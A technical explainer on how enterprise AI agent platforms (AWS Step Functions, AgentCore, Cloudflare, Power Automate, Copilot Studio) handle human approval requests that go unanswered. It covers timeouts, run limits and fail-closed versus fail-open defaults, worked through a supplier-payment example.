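# Timeouts and default outcomes for unanswered approval requests from enterprise AI agents

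## What an unanswered approval request is

An approval request is a message asking a named person or group to allow or refuse one specific action that an AI agent has proposed. Companies use these requests to keep a person in charge of payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other steps that are hard to reverse. The agent stops, and the action waits for an approver, a person entitled to answer. If no answer comes, the action stays blocked, goes ahead anyway or hangs, depending on settings that somebody chose earlier or never checked.

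An enterprise agent is a program built around a language model that operates other software to do business tasks, such as reading incoming mail, updating customer records, opening tickets and preparing payments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used agents and classifies 13 as enterprise agents. Most of the 13 are platforms on which a company assembles its own agents from triggers and actions. People are closely involved in setting up such an agent, but afterwards a new email or a changed database entry can start it, and it often runs without anyone taking part. So when the agent reaches a step that needs permission, there may be no one there to answer the request.

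AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends human approval for some agent actions but not all. It warns that reviewers who must look at every action start approving without reading, and that an agent that never has to ask has no limits. AWS would let an agent read data freely, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and set stricter rules for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea by bringing in a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the cost is above the sum the agent may spend alone, or the action is irreversible, however likely it is to succeed.

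For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers might ask on a Friday evening for permission to release 48,000 dollars to one of them. The payment is due on Monday, and the late fee is 480 dollars, one percent of the invoice. The only person in the company who may approve the payment has just gone on leave.

### Asking someone who is not there

Many approval requests avoid this problem because the person who must answer is already looking at the screen. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) entry describes such a prompt, still in development in September 2026. The agent pauses before using a tool, and the user sees in the same conversation what it is about to do and approves or denies it. A missing answer is easy to handle in this setting. El Bruno's *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents a small demonstration in which an agent requests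 approval for a simulated share order. The program asks up to five times and gives the user five seconds to answer each time. If it has no valid answer after the last attempt, about 25 seconds in all, it denies the order.

An asynchronous request goes to someone who will answer later, from an email, a chat message or a queue of tasks. Usually this is not the person who gave the agent its task. AWS likewise says that prompts suit cases where the user is also the approver, and asynchronous workflows suit those with a separate reviewer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company, gives a typical wait of minutes when a connected tool asks the user a question, and "months or years" when a stored workflow is held up for approval.

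The channel is a poor guide to whether a request is a prompt or an asynchronous request. A message in Microsoft Teams can be a prompt, if the user is in the middle of a conversation with the agent, or an asynchronous request, if it goes to a manager who is at dinner. The difference is whether anyone has reason to be there when it arrives. Five attempts of five seconds each would not reach an approver on leave, and the supplier payment needs a wait of days.

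### From creation to an end state

A request begins when the platform suspends the action and saves what the agent proposed. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system with 85 tools that suspends any call above a risk threshold, stores a snapshot of the call's parameters, and sends an approval request. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, attaches a deadline and a review package that nobody can alter. Freezing the details matters because the approver should be deciding about the same 48,000 dollars, going to the same bank account, that the agent will later send.

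Delivery of an approval request is a separate step that can fail on its own. Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow product, gives the notification email one of four statuses: pending, requested, sent or failed. "Sent" means that the email went out correctly, but the recipient may not have read it. If a sent message can't be found, the steps Microsoft recommends include refreshing the inbox and checking the spam folder.

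While a request is pending, the agent cannot tell whether the approver is considering it or is away. Older workflow software offers slightly more detail. The 2010 WS-HumanTask specification, published by the standards body OASIS for tasks that software assigns to people, distinguishes between tasks that several people could take, tasks that one person has claimed, and tasks on which work has begun. It also allows separate deadlines for starting and finishing a task. The start timer ends as soon as someone begins, so an approver can stop it by starting on a request and then leave without making a decision.

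A pending request can end in four ways:

- approved: the approver allows the action and the agent goes on;
- refused: the approver says no and the action does not happen;
- expired: the time set for answering runs out and the platform stops waiting;
- cancelled: someone withdraws the request, or the workflow that needed it comes to an end.

Products differ in which of these they recognise. Preloop's *Async Approvals*, the documentation of an approval service for agents, lists "approved", "declined" and "expired". Microsoft lists the final states of its basic approvals as "approved", "rejected" and "cancelled".

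An expired request is also different from an overdue one. Under the OASIS specification, a missed deadline can trigger a notice to other people or hand the task to someone else, but it does not itself close the task. IBM's *State transition diagrams for to-do tasks* gives separate durations for when a task is due, when it expires and when the system deletes it. In IBM's scheme, expiry ends a task. Escalation, which means sending an unanswered request to a further person or group after a set time, only adds a lasting mark to the task, so a request can be overdue and escalated but still open.

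### Why nobody answers

Most approval requests that go unanswered do so for ordinary reasons. The documentation of JBoss, an open-source software project, lists two reasons a task may need to move to someone else: its owner is on vacation or too busy with other work. A company can contribute to the second problem by requiring approval for trivial actions, which fill approvers' queues and leave important requests waiting among them.

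Some requests go unanswered because the approver never sees them. The *Troubleshooting* page for Cintra People, software that handles staff leave requests, says that alternate approvers by default receive notifications in the application but not by email. An alternate who works from an email inbox could go months without noticing a request. Microsoft removes guests from outside the company from the list of approvers if they have not accepted their invitation, and they get no email about the request.

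Requests can also stay pending because the approver "has left the business", which Cintra People lists among its known problems. Systems differ in how they handle new requests to such a person. According to Microsoft's *Common errors creating and assigning flow approvals*, Power Automate returns an error if none of the named approvers matches a user in the organisation. Under the OASIS specification, the system creates the task even when it finds nobody to assign, and the task waits until an administrator nominates someone. The error is more annoying but much better, because it exposes the problem on the first day.

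Occasionally a request appears unanswered even though the approver has responded. Microsoft warns that this can happen when a workflow creates a request in one step and starts waiting for the answer in a later one. If the approver answers before the later step begins, the workflow may get stuck waiting.

The waiting agent may not be able to tell these cases apart, but they need very different remedies. A second email may help if the approver missed the first one, but not if the approver has left the company or, as with the supplier payment, is on holiday.

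### Four clocks

In this field, "timeout" may refer to any of at least four periods that can run out while a request is pending. Each starts, stops and matters independently of the others.

The **approval timeout** is how long the platform is set to wait for an answer to one request. People often take this number from an example. Cloudflare's sample code for approving expenses uses seven days. With that setting, the Friday request for the supplier payment would stay open until the following Friday, four days after the money was due.

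The **run-duration limit** is the longest time a platform lets one workflow run last, including time spent waiting for people. All the approvals in a run share it. Kyndryl's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, the documentation of an IT services company, gives a request 30 minutes and the whole process two hours, so four consecutive requests that each took the full 30 minutes would leave no time for other work. A run can also end while a request is still open. Microsoft describes abandoned approvals that stay in the approver's list after their workflow has failed. The approver can still open them, but no workflow is waiting for the decision.

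A **connection or session timeout** limits how long two programs stay connected, and it is usually far shorter than the approval timeout. According to Preloop, the default is 30 to 60 seconds for most programs that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. People regularly take longer than that to respond. When the connection drops, the approver has not refused anything, and the request may still be pending. A program that treats the dropped connection as a "no" will report a refusal that never happened, and one that tries again may create a second request for the same action.

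The last clock, the **business deadline**, is set outside the software. The supplier's payment is due on Monday regardless of the platform's settings. Unless someone enters that date or derives the approval timeout from it, the platform will keep waiting past Monday without signaling a problem. A sensible arrangement for the payment would have the approval timeout expire well before the bank's last transfer on Monday, so that somebody can still step in, and would set the run-duration limit later than both. The connection timeout should not affect the result. Someone has to coordinate these limits, because a developer, the platform's vendor and whoever signed the supplier contract tend to set them separately.

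### Where the company stands on Monday

Suppose the approval timeout passes on Sunday evening without an answer. What happens to the proposed action at that moment is the default outcome.

If the default is **fail-closed**, the agent does not carry out the action. On Monday morning the request is closed, and the 48,000 dollars owed to the supplier are still in the company's account. Anyone who checks can see that the payment did not go out, and an employee authorized to pay by hand has the rest of the day to do it. If nobody does, the company owes 48,480 dollars. AWS treats blocking as the typical safe fallback, and El Bruno's rule for the share order, "Silence is not consent", also blocks the action.

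Under **fail-open**, the agent carries out the action as if someone had approved it. The supplier is paid on time, but nobody has checked the invoice. If it was genuine, the company has avoided a 480-dollar fee and some embarrassment. If a fraudster had changed the bank details, the company has sent 48,000 dollars to the wrong account and has to try to get it back. The documentation at harness.fabric.pro, a toolkit for running agents, lists fail-open, which it calls "assume-approved", as a choice beside "assume-rejected" for cases where approval is unavailable.

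A **stall** occurs when a request has no working deadline, so the action is neither carried out nor refused. It is the lack of a default outcome, but it is common enough in companies to belong beside the other two. AWS lists it as a common mistake, in which an agent with no timeout and no second person to ask waits indefinitely. A stall can also be deliberate. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for governing enterprise agents, lets an organisation choose between "terminate" and "hold" when an approval times out, and choosing "hold" without a second deadline creates a stall.

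An unanswered approval request can stall a task indefinitely even if the rest of the system is well engineered. Pan and Hou state that no valid task in their protocol can stall permanently, because every unfinished state has at least one way out. But something has to trigger that exit. A task waiting for approval can leave that state on an answer or a failure, and silence counts as neither unless a timer converts it into one of them.

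If the request to pay the supplier stalls, the immediate result is the same as under fail-closed. On Monday the money is in the account, the supplier is waiting and the fee is about to fall due. But the request remains open, and no refusal has appeared to prompt an employee to pay by hand, so the fee is more likely. If someone does notice and pays the supplier directly, the approver may come back from leave two weeks later and approve the old request, and the agent may then pay the supplier a second time.

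## How a paused agent waits and which limits end the wait

An agent that requests approval on Friday evening to pay a supplier has to wait until somebody answers, and some methods of pausing a program do not last that long. The developer chooses the method while building the agent, usually long before anyone considers how holidays might delay an answer.

### Blocking and durable waits

In a **blocking wait**, the agent's program sends the request and stays open, but pauses at the line of code that needs the answer. The invoice, the bank details and the agent's place in its task are all held in the computer's memory. This approach is easy to code and works well for pauses as short as the 25 seconds in El Bruno's share-order demonstration.

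A program that keeps running while it waits for someone to approve a payment is fragile over a weekend. If the server restarts for a security update on Saturday, the program stops and loses everything in its memory. The approver still has the emailed request and may press "approve" on Sunday, but no program is waiting for her answer, so the payment does not go out. The developer can have the program start again from the beginning, but then the agent repeats work it had already done and resends any messages it had sent.

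In a **durable wait**, the platform saves the run's state to storage and lets the program stop. The approver's answer is an event that triggers the platform to load the saved state and continue from there. Cloudflare describes workflow approvals of this kind that can last for months without keeping an agent running. A restart during the wait does not affect the saved state. If a restart happens while the agent is working, the platform has to go back to the last saved step and may repeat some of the work.

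AWS Step Functions, which runs a business process as a series of steps, offers Standard and Express workflows. An Express workflow may run a step more than once, which is a serious problem if the step makes a payment. AWS's *Best practices for Step Functions* therefore suggests Standard for actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as human approval of orders and the processing of payments. Express could not handle the supplier payment anyway, because it cannot wait for an outside answer and its runs end after five minutes.

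Durable waits are also cheap. According to AWS's *Choosing workflow type in Step Functions*, the price of a Standard workflow depends on how many steps it completes, so spending a week on one step adds no more to the count than spending a minute on it. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, a paid account can have 50,000 workflow runs active at once, but waiting runs don't count, so millions can wait together. If the account is already at its limit when the approver answers, the run joins a queue. BlinkOps, a workflow automation platform, has the same rule. Because of the queue, a run approved five minutes before the bank's last transfer could still miss it.

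The platform may not save everything the approver needs. Step Functions passes at most 256 KiB of data from one step to the next, and AWS recommends putting anything larger in S3, its file storage service, and passing on a reference. AWS also recommends storing the agent's reasoning and data sources before the notification goes out. For reviewers who cannot sign in to the approval system, it suggests a temporary link to the file. Such a link suits an approver who answers within the hour, but it may have expired after a weekend, leaving the approver with a request for 48,000 dollars and nothing to check it against. Creating the link when the approver opens the request would be safer.

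### The Step Functions callback, step by step

The durable wait in Step Functions depends on a callback, a message that an outside program sends to restart a paused run. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* and its security guidance together give the sequence:

1. The run reaches the step that needs approval. Step Functions generates a task token, a random string that identifies this one pause, and the workflow copies the token into a message along with the details of the payment.
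2. The message goes to an approval application through a queue, an email service or a web address. The run pauses.
3. The application shows the payment to the approver. She does not deal with Step Functions herself, because the application holds the credentials for that. They must belong to the same AWS account, or the token will not work.
4. The application returns the token with one of two calls, SendTaskSuccess or SendTaskFailure. Success moves the run to its next step, with any data the application has attached. Failure raises an error.
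5. If neither call arrives in time, one of two timers, TimeoutSeconds or HeartbeatSeconds, makes the step fail with a timeout error. A Catch clause, which tells Step Functions where to go after an error, then leads to a second reviewer, a manager or a safe fallback such as blocking the payment.

If there is no Catch clause, the timeout fails the whole run, including any work that had nothing to do with the payment.

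Even with a Catch clause, it is easy to mishandle a refusal as a timeout. If the application reports a refusal through SendTaskFailure, it reaches the Catch clause just as a timeout does. A clause that treats all errors alike would send a payment that the approver refused on Saturday to her manager, as if nobody had answered. The developer has to either separate the two by error name or report the refusal as a "success" with a "no" in its data for the next step to read.

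The other mistake is to use a general retry rule on an approval step. According to AWS's *Task workflow state*, Step Functions turns to the Catch clause only when the step has no retry rule or has used up its retries. AWS's sample rule for a brief server fault retries up to six times, which is sensible when each attempt takes seconds. If a developer applied the same rule to every error on an approval step with a two-day timeout, the approver on leave would get seven requests over two weeks before anyone else heard about the payment. Step Functions also generates a new token after each timeout, which the approval application has to store.

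### What the two timers measure

TimeoutSeconds limits the total time a step may take, counted from its start. HeartbeatSeconds limits the gap between heartbeats, which are signals from the outside program that it is still working. According to AWS's *send-task-heartbeat*, each signal resets the heartbeat clock. Heartbeats do not extend the total time, which AWS describes as the maximum allowed duration of the task.

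AWS recommends heartbeats for callbacks because a missed heartbeat suggests that a task has failed rather than slowed down. This works for automated tasks, but a person reviewing an invoice doesn't send heartbeats, so the approval application can send them while the request is open. The heartbeat timeout is then used to check that the application is still running, and the overall timeout limits how long the approver has to answer.

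If the supplier payment request goes out at five on Friday afternoon and the company wants to know by nine on Monday morning that nobody has answered, TimeoutSeconds should be 230,400 (64 hours). With HeartbeatSeconds at 600 and a signal every five minutes, the step would fail within ten minutes if the approval application crashed on Saturday. Without heartbeats, the company would not find out until Monday.

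If the application sends no heartbeats, HeartbeatSeconds acts as an ordinary deadline, and probably a very short one. AWS's sample code for a callback sets it to 600 seconds, so a developer who copies the sample unchanged into an approval workflow gives the approver ten minutes to respond. AWS also uses the same error name, States.Timeout, for both timers, so the Catch clause may not be able to distinguish a dead application from an approver who hasn't responded. A developer who wants to handle the two cases differently should test this.

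A fixed 64-hour timeout is right only for requests sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday. Step Functions can also read the timeout from the run's own data, through the TimeoutSecondsPath setting. An earlier step could calculate how many seconds remain before the payment is due, subtract a few hours for somebody to step in, and pass the result on. This ties the approval timeout to the payment deadline, whatever day the invoice arrives.

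If the developer sets neither timer, both default to 99,999,999 seconds, a little over three years. However, AWS's *Step Functions service quotas*, in the July 2026 edition for its European cloud, limits a Standard run to one year, including idle time, and customers cannot have the limit raised. A run that reaches the limit fails, so it cannot escalate the request in a later step. A payment due on the third day would effectively be stalled. The history stays available for 90 days after the run closes.

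Some developers may prefer to have the workflow check a database for the answer every few minutes instead of using a callback. However, a Standard run fails when its history reaches 25,000 events. If the workflow checks every five minutes and each check adds ten events, the run fails in less than nine days. Heartbeats do not cause this problem because they add nothing to the history.

### Fifteen minutes in AgentCore

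Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service for agents, usually runs each session in its own small virtual machine, called a microVM, and shuts the machine down when the session appears to be over. To check whether a session is still active, the service sends regular health checks to the /ping address in the agent's program. The program returns "HealthyBusy" if it has work in the background and "Healthy" if it is idle. AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* explains that a session ends by default after 15 idle minutes but stays alive while it reports that it is busy.

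A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so if it blocks while waiting for a reviewer, it cannot answer /ping. AWS ends the session after 15 minutes of unresponsive checks, so a reviewer who takes twenty minutes to answer will find the agent gone, even though nothing was wrong with it. Developers can easily miss this failure in testing because they usually review the requests themselves and approve them straight away.

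When the session ends, AWS shuts down the microVM and wipes its memory. A later call with the same session ID starts a new machine, which has no record of the proposed payment unless the developer saved it somewhere else. AWS calls session state "ephemeral" and advises against relying on it for long-term storage.

The remedy is to move the wait to a separate thread or to non-blocking code, and to register it as a background task. AWS's development kit then reports the agent as busy until the task is complete. For developers who write their own health check, the documentation is contradictory. In June 2026 AWS required each reply to include the time of the last status update, and warned that without it even a busy session would time out. By September, AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* described this timestamp as optional and warned that putting the current time in every reply can keep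 idle sessions alive for hours. The later advice is the one to follow, preferably with a test in which the reviewer takes longer than 15 minutes.

A well-behaved agent still runs into a second limit. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* gives a microVM a maximum lifetime of eight hours, which starts at its creation and cannot be reset. A microVM created at 5 p.m. on Friday would be shut down by 1 a.m. on Saturday. Tarre (2026) reported in August, in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, that AWS had added runtime instances, whose sessions can last up to 14 days. That would cover the weekend, but a machine would have to stay up for three days to wait for one approval, and a crash could still lose anything the developer had not saved.

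Step Functions is a better place for the wait. It can now run AgentCore agents as steps in a workflow, and AWS mentions adding human approval around them. The approval has to be a separate step because Step Functions does not support the callback on the AgentCore step. For the supplier payment, the agent proposes the payment in one step, the workflow waits for the approver in the next, and a third step sends the money. The agent's session can end on Friday evening without affecting the request.

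### Confirmation without a timer

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an older AWS service, has a built-in confirmation feature in which nothing waits on AWS's side. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes two calls. In the first, the agent returns the proposed action and its details to the calling application. The application asks the user to confirm or deny the action, then sends the choice back in the second call.

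If the user neither approves nor denies the request, the application makes no second call. AWS leaves timeouts and escalation to the calling application, so its developer has to decide how long to wait and when to treat silence as a denial. The session also limits the wait. According to AWS's *idleSessionTtlInSeconds*, a session expires after a set period without conversation, and Amazon Bedrock then deletes its data. The application's timer should run out before then, while the agent still has the conversation that the answer belongs to.

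A missing timer does little harm if the user is also the approver, but it could do more harm in an application that forwards the approval request to a manager. AWS renamed the service Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, so new projects will have to use something else.

### Cloudflare's three patterns

Cloudflare offers three ways to pause for approval and distinguishes them by who introduces the pause.

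The shortest wait, typically minutes long, starts outside the agent, when a company that offers a tool through the Model Context Protocol requires something from the user during a call to the tool. The agent passes the request to the user as a form or as a link to another site, for example to sign in or make a payment. The agent's code replies to the tool only after the user responds, so this is close to a blocking wait and depends on somebody being at the screen.

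Workflow approvals are for waits of months or years. The application developer calls waitForApproval where the workflow should pause and sets a timeout, such as 30 minutes or seven days. If the timeout expires, the workflow continues without an approval, and the developer's code must handle that case.

The third pattern is for agents that write code. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the language model writes a short program that uses several tools, and the developer marks the tools that need approval. In Cloudflare's example, the marked action creates an issue, an entry in a project's list of problems, on the code-hosting site GitHub. When the program reaches that action, Cloudflare's runtime records the action and stops the program. After the approval, the runtime reruns the program from the beginning, using saved results from a log instead of repeating the calls already completed. It then carries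 out the approved action and continues. The request stays open until an expiry time that the developer sets, and both the request and the log survive if the agent shuts down.

The supplier payment should go through a workflow approval that times out before the bank's last transfer on Monday. Without a timeout, a forgotten run in Step Functions would end only after a year, and a Cloudflare workflow can run forever if it stays within its limits on processor time and number of steps. Cloudflare limits a timed sleep to 365 days but lists no such limit for a workflow waiting for an event.

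### Limits compared

Platforms also differ in whether time spent waiting for people counts towards a run's time limit. BlinkOps does not count it. In its own example, a workflow with a two-hour limit runs for an hour, waits three hours for an answer and still finishes within the limit, because the platform records only the hour of work. The table gives the limits as they stood in the second half of 2026.

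| Platform | Limit | Does waiting count? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions, Standard | 1 year per run | Yes | The run fails |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime | 15 idle minutes by default; 8 hours in total on a microVM, up to 14 days on an instance | Yes towards the total; towards idle time only if the agent does not report itself busy | The session's machine shuts down; a later call can start a new one |
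| AWS Bedrock Agents Classic, user confirmation | None stated for the confirmation | Not applicable | The calling application decides |
| Cloudflare Workflows | No time limit per run; 365 days for one timed sleep | Not applicable | Not applicable to the run |
| BlinkOps | 14 days per paused step; at most 12 hours of work per run | No | The paused step completes by itself and the workflow continues |
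| Microsoft Power Automate | 30 days per run | Yes | The run ends |

When several people have to approve in turn, a limit on each pause gives later approvers more time than a limit on the whole run. Suppose a large payment needs three approvals, and the first two approvers take 12 days each. In Power Automate, which limits the whole run to 30 days, the third approver has six days left, even if the request appears to allow more. In BlinkOps, which limits each pause to 14 days, the third approver would have the full 14 days.

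## The 30-day limit on Power Automate and Copilot Studio flows

A flow is a workflow in Power Automate. Each time something triggers the flow, such as a new invoice, Power Automate starts a new run, which can last at most 30 days. Jones (2026), in *Power Automate’s 30-Day Run Limit*, quotes this rule from Microsoft's limits page, which he checked on 24 August 2026. The 30 days begin when the run starts and include time spent waiting for approvals. Any steps still pending at the end time out. Moving to another branch or a later approval does not restart the 30 days.

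The limit has existed since at least 2018, when SharePains' *Microsoft Flow this is the limit* copied the same 30-day figure from Microsoft's page. The product was then named Microsoft Flow.

According to *Power Automate Key Default Timeouts* (2026), an approval without its own timeout waits for as long as the run can last, so the 30-day limit also serves as the approval's timeout.

### 28, 29 or 29.5 days

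An approval may not get the full 30 days. In a support article, Microsoft says that Power Automate enforces the approval timeout at 29.5 days and that any flow still running after 30 days fails. The same article describes the customer's problem as approvals timing out after 28 days. *Long run automate flow* (Arshad, 2026), a question on Microsoft's help site, describes a leave-request flow that expires after 29 days without an answer. Microsoft doesn't explain these differences, so it is safer for makers not to rely on the last two days.

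If 29.5 days is right and the approval starts with the run, the flow has 12 hours left after the approval times out. That is enough for automated clean-up steps, such as marking the request as expired and emailing the person responsible, but too little to ask a second approver. If the run began at 9 a.m., for example, the approval would time out at 9 p.m. and the run would end at 9 a.m. the next day, so a second approver would have only the night to answer.

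The article also doesn't specify whether the 29.5 days start with the run or with the approval. If they start with the approval, a request sent one day into the run would still be open when the run fails, leaving no time for clean-up.

A failure on day 30 is also hard to investigate because Microsoft keeps a run's history for only about 30 days. Jones recommends storing the outcome and the important dates in a separate business record.

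### Three approvals in one run

Suppose an agent proposes a contract with a new supplier, and a flow asks procurement, legal and finance for approval, one after another. They take 12, 11 and 9 days to answer.

| Approver | Request sent | Time needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Day 0 | 12 days | Day 12 |
| Legal | Day 12 | 11 days | Day 23 |
| Finance | Day 23 | 9 days | Would come on day 32 |

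The run ends on day 30, two days before finance would have answered. None of the three approvers needed more than 12 days, and finance was the fastest, but it had only seven days left when the request reached it. If the flow kept the earlier answers only within the run, the company now has to ask procurement and legal again.

The simplest solution is to ask all three approvers at once, so that the last answer would arrive on day 12. But the lawyers may then spend days on a contract that procurement refuses. If the order matters, the maker can set a timeout for each approval to keep the total well below 30 days, though procurement would miss a ten-day deadline. A process that really needs 32 days has to be split across more than one run.

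### Setting a shorter timeout

The maker enters the timeout in the approval action's settings, using the standard ISO 8601 notation for durations. P5D means five days and PT5M means five minutes. The T separates days and months from hours and minutes, so P5M would mean five months, far longer than a run can last. For the supplier payment, the 64 hours from Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. would be P2DT16H, or two days and 16 hours.

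Flow timeouts count calendar days. Jones gives the example of a purchase approval that expires after seven business days, which is nine or eleven calendar days depending on the weekday the request is sent. A maker who enters P7D for this rule gives the approver only five business days.

As well as a timeout, the flow needs instructions for what to do after the approval times out. By default, a step in a flow runs only if the previous step succeeded. A timed-out approval has not succeeded, so Power Automate skips the steps that depend on it and the run fails. The supplier payment would not go out, and neither would any message the maker had placed later in the flow. Jones warns that when a request times out without notice, people can't tell whether it was rejected, lost or still pending.

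To handle the timeout, the maker changes the order of events with a setting named "Configure run after":

1. Set a timeout on the approval action, well below the 30-day limit.
2. Add a parallel branch after the approval.
3. On the first step of the branch, open "Configure run after", select "has timed out" and clear "is successful".
4. Fill the branch with the steps that should follow when nobody answers.
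5. Test it with a timeout of a few minutes and leave the request unanswered.

Jones recommends that the branch give the business record a visible "Expired" status and notify its owner, who can then restart the process.

The timeout branch cannot extend a run past 30 days. On Microsoft's user forum, someone advised lukasa3 to catch the timeout after 30 days and send the approval again for another 30. lukasa3 doubted that this would work, since the whole flow seemed to fail after 30 days regardless. The doubt was justified, because a new request sent from the branch still belongs to the old run. But if the approval times out after five days, the branch has more than three weeks left to run.

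### The same branch can refuse or approve

Power Automate lets the maker put any action in the timeout branch. The flow is fail-closed if that branch marks the supplier payment as expired and emails the accounts department, but fail-open if it sends the $48,000. The "has timed out" setting is the same in both cases, so anyone checking the flow has to look at the steps inside the branch.

A maker can also create a fail-open flow by accident. To stop runs from failing, she might skip the separate branch and let the step after the approval run after either "is successful" or "has timed out". That step is usually a condition that checks the approver's answer. If the condition is "Pay unless the answer is Reject", the payment goes through when nobody answers, whereas "Pay if the answer is Approve" would block it. The two conditions give the same result whenever somebody answers, so testing one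 approval and one rejection would not reveal the problem.

### Why a longer delay or a child flow does not help

Makers who need more than 30 days often try to extend the run from within. Jones goes through several of these attempts.

A Delay action pauses the flow before its next step. The maker can enter more than 30 days, but the Delay is part of the run, which still ends on day 30. The same limit applies to a loop that checks for an answer. *Power Automate Key Default Timeouts* also lists a default limit of one hour for a "Do until" loop.

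A child flow is a flow that another flow, the parent, calls to do part of its work. In the contract example, the maker might put the finance approval in a child flow that starts on day 23. Even if the child had 30 days of its own, the parent, which needs the approval before it can sign the contract, would still end on day 30. Microsoft does not document child flows as a way to extend the parent's run.

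Starting a new copy of the flow every 29 days gets around the limit, but Jones warns that this can send duplicate requests and lose track of which answer belongs to which request. The restarts can also continue indefinitely. A later run can safely take over only if it starts from a saved record of what has already happened.

Microsoft has planned to allow runs longer than 30 days. According to azurecurve's *New functionality in Microsoft Power Automate 2023 Wave 2* (2023), Microsoft scheduled a preview for November 2023 and a full release for March 2024, then apparently dropped the feature from the plan. Microsoft's *What's new and planned for Power Automate* listed it again, with a preview in October 2024 and no full release date. Microsoft's plan for April to September 2026 lists no such feature for cloud flows, the standard kind of flow in Power Automate.

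Some flows may be able to run for longer than 30 days. Microsoft's archived release note *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* describes runs of up to one year for flows that use only built-in actions and one particular connector to Microsoft's business database. An AI-generated reply to Arshad repeated this in March 2026, but it is unclear whether the exception still exists. A flow that waits for an approval probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because it also uses the Approvals connector.

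### Two flows and a database

For approvals that may take longer than 30 days, Microsoft recommends using two flows, with no run open between them. The approval itself sits in Dataverse, the current name of the Common Data Service database. In the contract example, the finance approval would work like this:

1. A request flow saves the contract details and uses the action "Create an approval (v2)" to send the request. This action does not wait for the answer, so the run ends shortly afterwards.
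2. The approval stays in Dataverse for as long as finance needs.
3. When finance answers, Dataverse records the response, and this triggers a separate response flow.
4. The response flow finds the contract that belongs to the approval, checks the answer and either goes ahead or records the refusal.

Finance can now answer on day 32, or day 200, because the response flow's clock starts only when it does.

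This is another durable wait, but here the maker has to decide what to save, because the response flow can't read the supplier's name or the price from the request flow's variables once the request flow has ended. Jones recommends saving a business record that includes the approval's ID, the current stage, the approver, the due date, the status and the outcome. The ID is essential because the response flow uses it to match finance's approval to the right contract.

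The two-flow design also removes the process's only deadline. Under the 30-day limit, a forgotten request eventually ended, but with two flows it can stay open in Dataverse indefinitely. The response flow starts only when a response is recorded, so if nobody answers, the process stalls.

The company therefore needs a third flow that runs on a schedule, perhaps every morning, to find requests past their due date. It can mark them as expired, tell the owner and, where Power Automate supports it, cancel the approval. It can also send reminders. Jones adds that this flow needs an owner and its own alerts, or a week of failed runs could pass unnoticed. The response flow should also check the record's status before it acts, in case finance approves a request that the scheduled flow has already closed.

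Arshad's company could not use Microsoft's design because it has no Dataverse. Jones says that a list in SharePoint, Microsoft's document and list service, can store the status and dates of a long process but does not make the approval last longer. For leave requests, it might work to let each approval expire after two weeks, record this in the list, and have a scheduled flow send a new request if the leave is still undecided. The employee's request could then stay open for months without any run approaching the limit.

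### Flows inside Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, has its own workflows, called agent flows, which can work alone or as tools for an agent. Whether the 30-day limit applies to them is unconfirmed. Microsoft describes agent flows as distinct from Power Automate's cloud flows, and its instructions for agent-flow approvals give no maximum run time.

The 30-day limit probably applies to agent flows too. Microsoft lets makers convert a Power Automate flow into an agent flow, and *Understanding Copilot Studio Agent Flows*, a personal blog post, says that Copilot Studio's flows use Power Automate in the background. Neither is proof, and it is just as unclear whether the limit applies to Copilot Studio's newer workflows. Until Microsoft publishes a figure, makers should keep agent-flow approvals under 30 days, which does little harm if the real limit is longer.

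A flow that an agent calls during a conversation has a much shorter limit. Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents* explains that the flow must respond within 100 seconds, or the agent gets an error. A manager may need two days to approve an expense, so an approval cannot happen inside that call.

In Microsoft's solution, the flow responds to the agent immediately and asks the manager afterwards. The agent tells the user that it has submitted the expense and carries on. When the manager answers, the flow calls the agent again with the "Execute Agent" action. This starts a new session, so the maker has to pass on the original conversation's ID to connect the two.

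If the manager never answers, the flow never makes that second call. The user, who was told that the expense is on its way, hears nothing more. A timeout branch in this kind of flow should also call the agent so it can tell the user that nobody has answered.

Microsoft's newer *Asynchronous response support for agent flows* describes an "Asynchronous response" setting that lets a flow run beyond the usual two minutes and report back to the agent automatically. Microsoft fully supports these reports in Teams but not in Microsoft 365 Copilot or on telephone channels. However, *Combining Agent Flows with Agents* tells makers to turn the setting off, or the flow won't appear among the agent's tools. An earlier copy of the newer document limited the setting to environments on new infrastructure, which may explain the difference. Makers should test the setting in the channel their users will have.

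### What Copilot Studio does about silence

An agent or agent flow in Copilot Studio can send a person a request in several ways, but Microsoft gives a rule for unanswered requests in only one of them.

| Human step | Who can answer | If nobody answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual stage of a multistage approval | The named approvers, in Teams, Outlook or Power Automate | No rule stated | Preview |
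| Request for information | Any of the people asked, in Outlook; the first reply counts | No rule stated | Preview in November 2025 |
| Human supervision of computer use | The maker, or in some setups a designated supervisor | The agent stops after the configured timeout | Preview |
| Per-tool approval | The person in the conversation or channel | No rule stated | In development in early September 2026 |

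A **multistage approval** combines several decisions in one action of an agent flow. People decide the manual stages, and in the others an AI model approves or rejects the request according to written instructions. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* says that an approval normally moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends the process. The maker can set a manual stage to accept the first response or to require everyone's approval. If everyone must approve, one absent person can hold up the request, and Microsoft's instructions for the stage don't include a timeout.

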